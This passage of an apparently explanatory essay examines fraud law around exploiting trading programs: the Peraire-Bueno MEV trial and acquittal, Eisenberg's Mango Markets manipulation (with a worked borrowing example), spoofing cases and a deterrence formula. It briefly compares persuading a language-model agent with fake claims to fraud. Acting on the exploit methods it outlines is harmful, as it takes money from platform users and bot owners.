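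Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and three related conspiracies. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the victim's decision. The case therefore depended on whether the brothers had made such a statement to any person or program.

The prosecution said they had done so twice, by announcing purchases they meant to turn into sales and by sending the invalid signature. Prosecutor Danielle Kudla called nearly every step a trick aimed at these specific bots. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades had they known what was coming. MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but according to its specifications, it was meant to stop validators from changing blocks. Its developer, Flashbots, fixed the bug within a day.

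James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that a proposed transaction carries no promise about the order in which transactions will appear. Judge Jessica Clarke asked him whether slashing, a penalty that Ethereum takes from the deposits of misbehaving validators, worked like a rule. The brothers had paid this penalty. Looby said it was only a disincentive.

Another dispute was over what prosecutors called an "honest validator". Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, objected to this theory of fraud in a brief to the court, arguing that a conviction would impose an alien code of conduct on the people who run Ethereum. The DeFi Education Fund (2025) also supported acquittal. If validators committed fraud whenever they departed from what others expected, it would be hard to say which departures were criminal.

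The month-long trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree. On 16 November 2026, Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found that prosecutors had failed to show a material misrepresentation, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post. She added that the trades did not take place on a regulated market whose rules forbade them.

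The invalid signature contained false information, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false entries had no effect on how the relay behaved. The relay released the block because of a bug.

The judge left open whether the scheme was moral and whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not used. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, *Code is Law*, 2026). The brothers' case is probably over, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlocked jury.

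### Mango Markets

Judge Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who took about $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in October 2022. The platform automatically lent money against users' tokens, valuing them at the market price. Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's own token, then borrowed against his holdings at the inflated price with no intention of repaying.

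Suppose someone holds 10 million tokens worth 5 cents each, and the platform lends up to half their value. He can borrow $250,000. If he raises the price to $1 by trading with himself, he can borrow $5 million. When the price falls back, he can default and keep the money, losing only the tokens. A bank's loan officer would probably ask why an obscure asset had risen twentyfold in an afternoon.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the Mango platform had measured the collateral's price correctly and had never asked him to promise repayment. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan. The judge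 threw out the manipulation convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place, so his decision doesn't mean that Eisenberg's self-trading was legal.

The government has appealed. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide described borrowers' obligations. They also compared Mango's program with the software banks use to approve loans, and nobody thinks it is legal to deceive that software. Because a jury had found Eisenberg guilty, the appeals court could restore that verdict. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

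Human supervision played a part at Mango. People paused the platform after the theft, and Eisenberg returned about $67 million in a deal that Mango's token holders voted to accept. Mango fared better than the bots' owners, but that depended on Eisenberg being willing to negotiate.

### Where the line lies

Coscia and the Peraire-Bueno brothers did rather similar things. Both showed other people's programs an offer to trade, expected the programs to react, and withdrew the offer before it could go through. Coscia went to prison and the brothers went free, although they also exploited a software bug, which if anything makes their conduct look worse. The main legal difference was that Congress had banned Coscia's method by name on futures exchanges, while Ethereum had no such rule.

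A platform's operators can therefore affect what counts as fraud by writing clear terms. A lending platform that made users promise to repay and forbade them to manipulate prices would have a much stronger case than Mango had. But some blockchain systems avoid such terms because their designers want the code to be the only rule. The European Union has banned manipulation of many crypto-assets since December 2024, so European courts might treat similar schemes differently. However, the legislation does not cover fully decentralised services.

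Courts also have not settled whether someone can deceive a program. The judge in Eisenberg's case gave weight to the fact that the platform had measured a real price. By that reasoning, anyone who learned exactly how a program responds and gave it only true inputs might not be guilty of fraud, however harmful the result. The prosecutors' comparison with bank software supports the opposite conclusion, since a borrower who lies on an online form commits fraud even if no person reads it. Text that persuades a language-model agent seems more like the lie on the form than a manipulated price, so the Eisenberg ruling would probably do little to protect someone who defrauds an agent with fake claims.

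### Whom the law deters

Let G be what an exploit earns, q the chance of punishment and P the punishment's cost to the attacker. Someone who cares only about money will go ahead if:

G > q × P

A trader who would give up $10 million to avoid three years in prison should pass up an illegal gain of $1.4 million if the chance of that sentence is above 14%. Even a certain three-year sentence wouldn't deter him from a gain of $25 million unless the court also took the money back.

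On a regulated exchange, q can be fairly high. Brokers check their customers' identities, and exchanges record every order, which is how prosecutors could compare what happened to Coscia's large and small orders. But the law has not ended spoofing. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders between 2008 and 2016, including several years after the ban. The traders took the risk even though the bank had plenty to lose, perhaps because they thought nobody would notice.

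For a hacker who hides his identity or lives in a country that won't extradite him, q may be close to zero. The Russian-speaking hackers behind the automated attack that Google described probably didn't worry much about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Identifying the attacker can be difficult even when police have a suspect. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* covers the 2026 trial of a consultant accused of taking about $53 million through bugs in a cryptocurrency exchange. His lawyers told the jury that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard".

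In regulated markets, the law probably prevents a good deal of exploitation by established firms, which are among the most capable potential attackers because they have the best data, the fastest connections and the most skilled staff. A bank that trained an adversary against a rival's trading program would leave records, and any employee could report it. The remaining attackers are mostly people whom courts can't reach and people who exploit a program in ways that no law clearly forbids.
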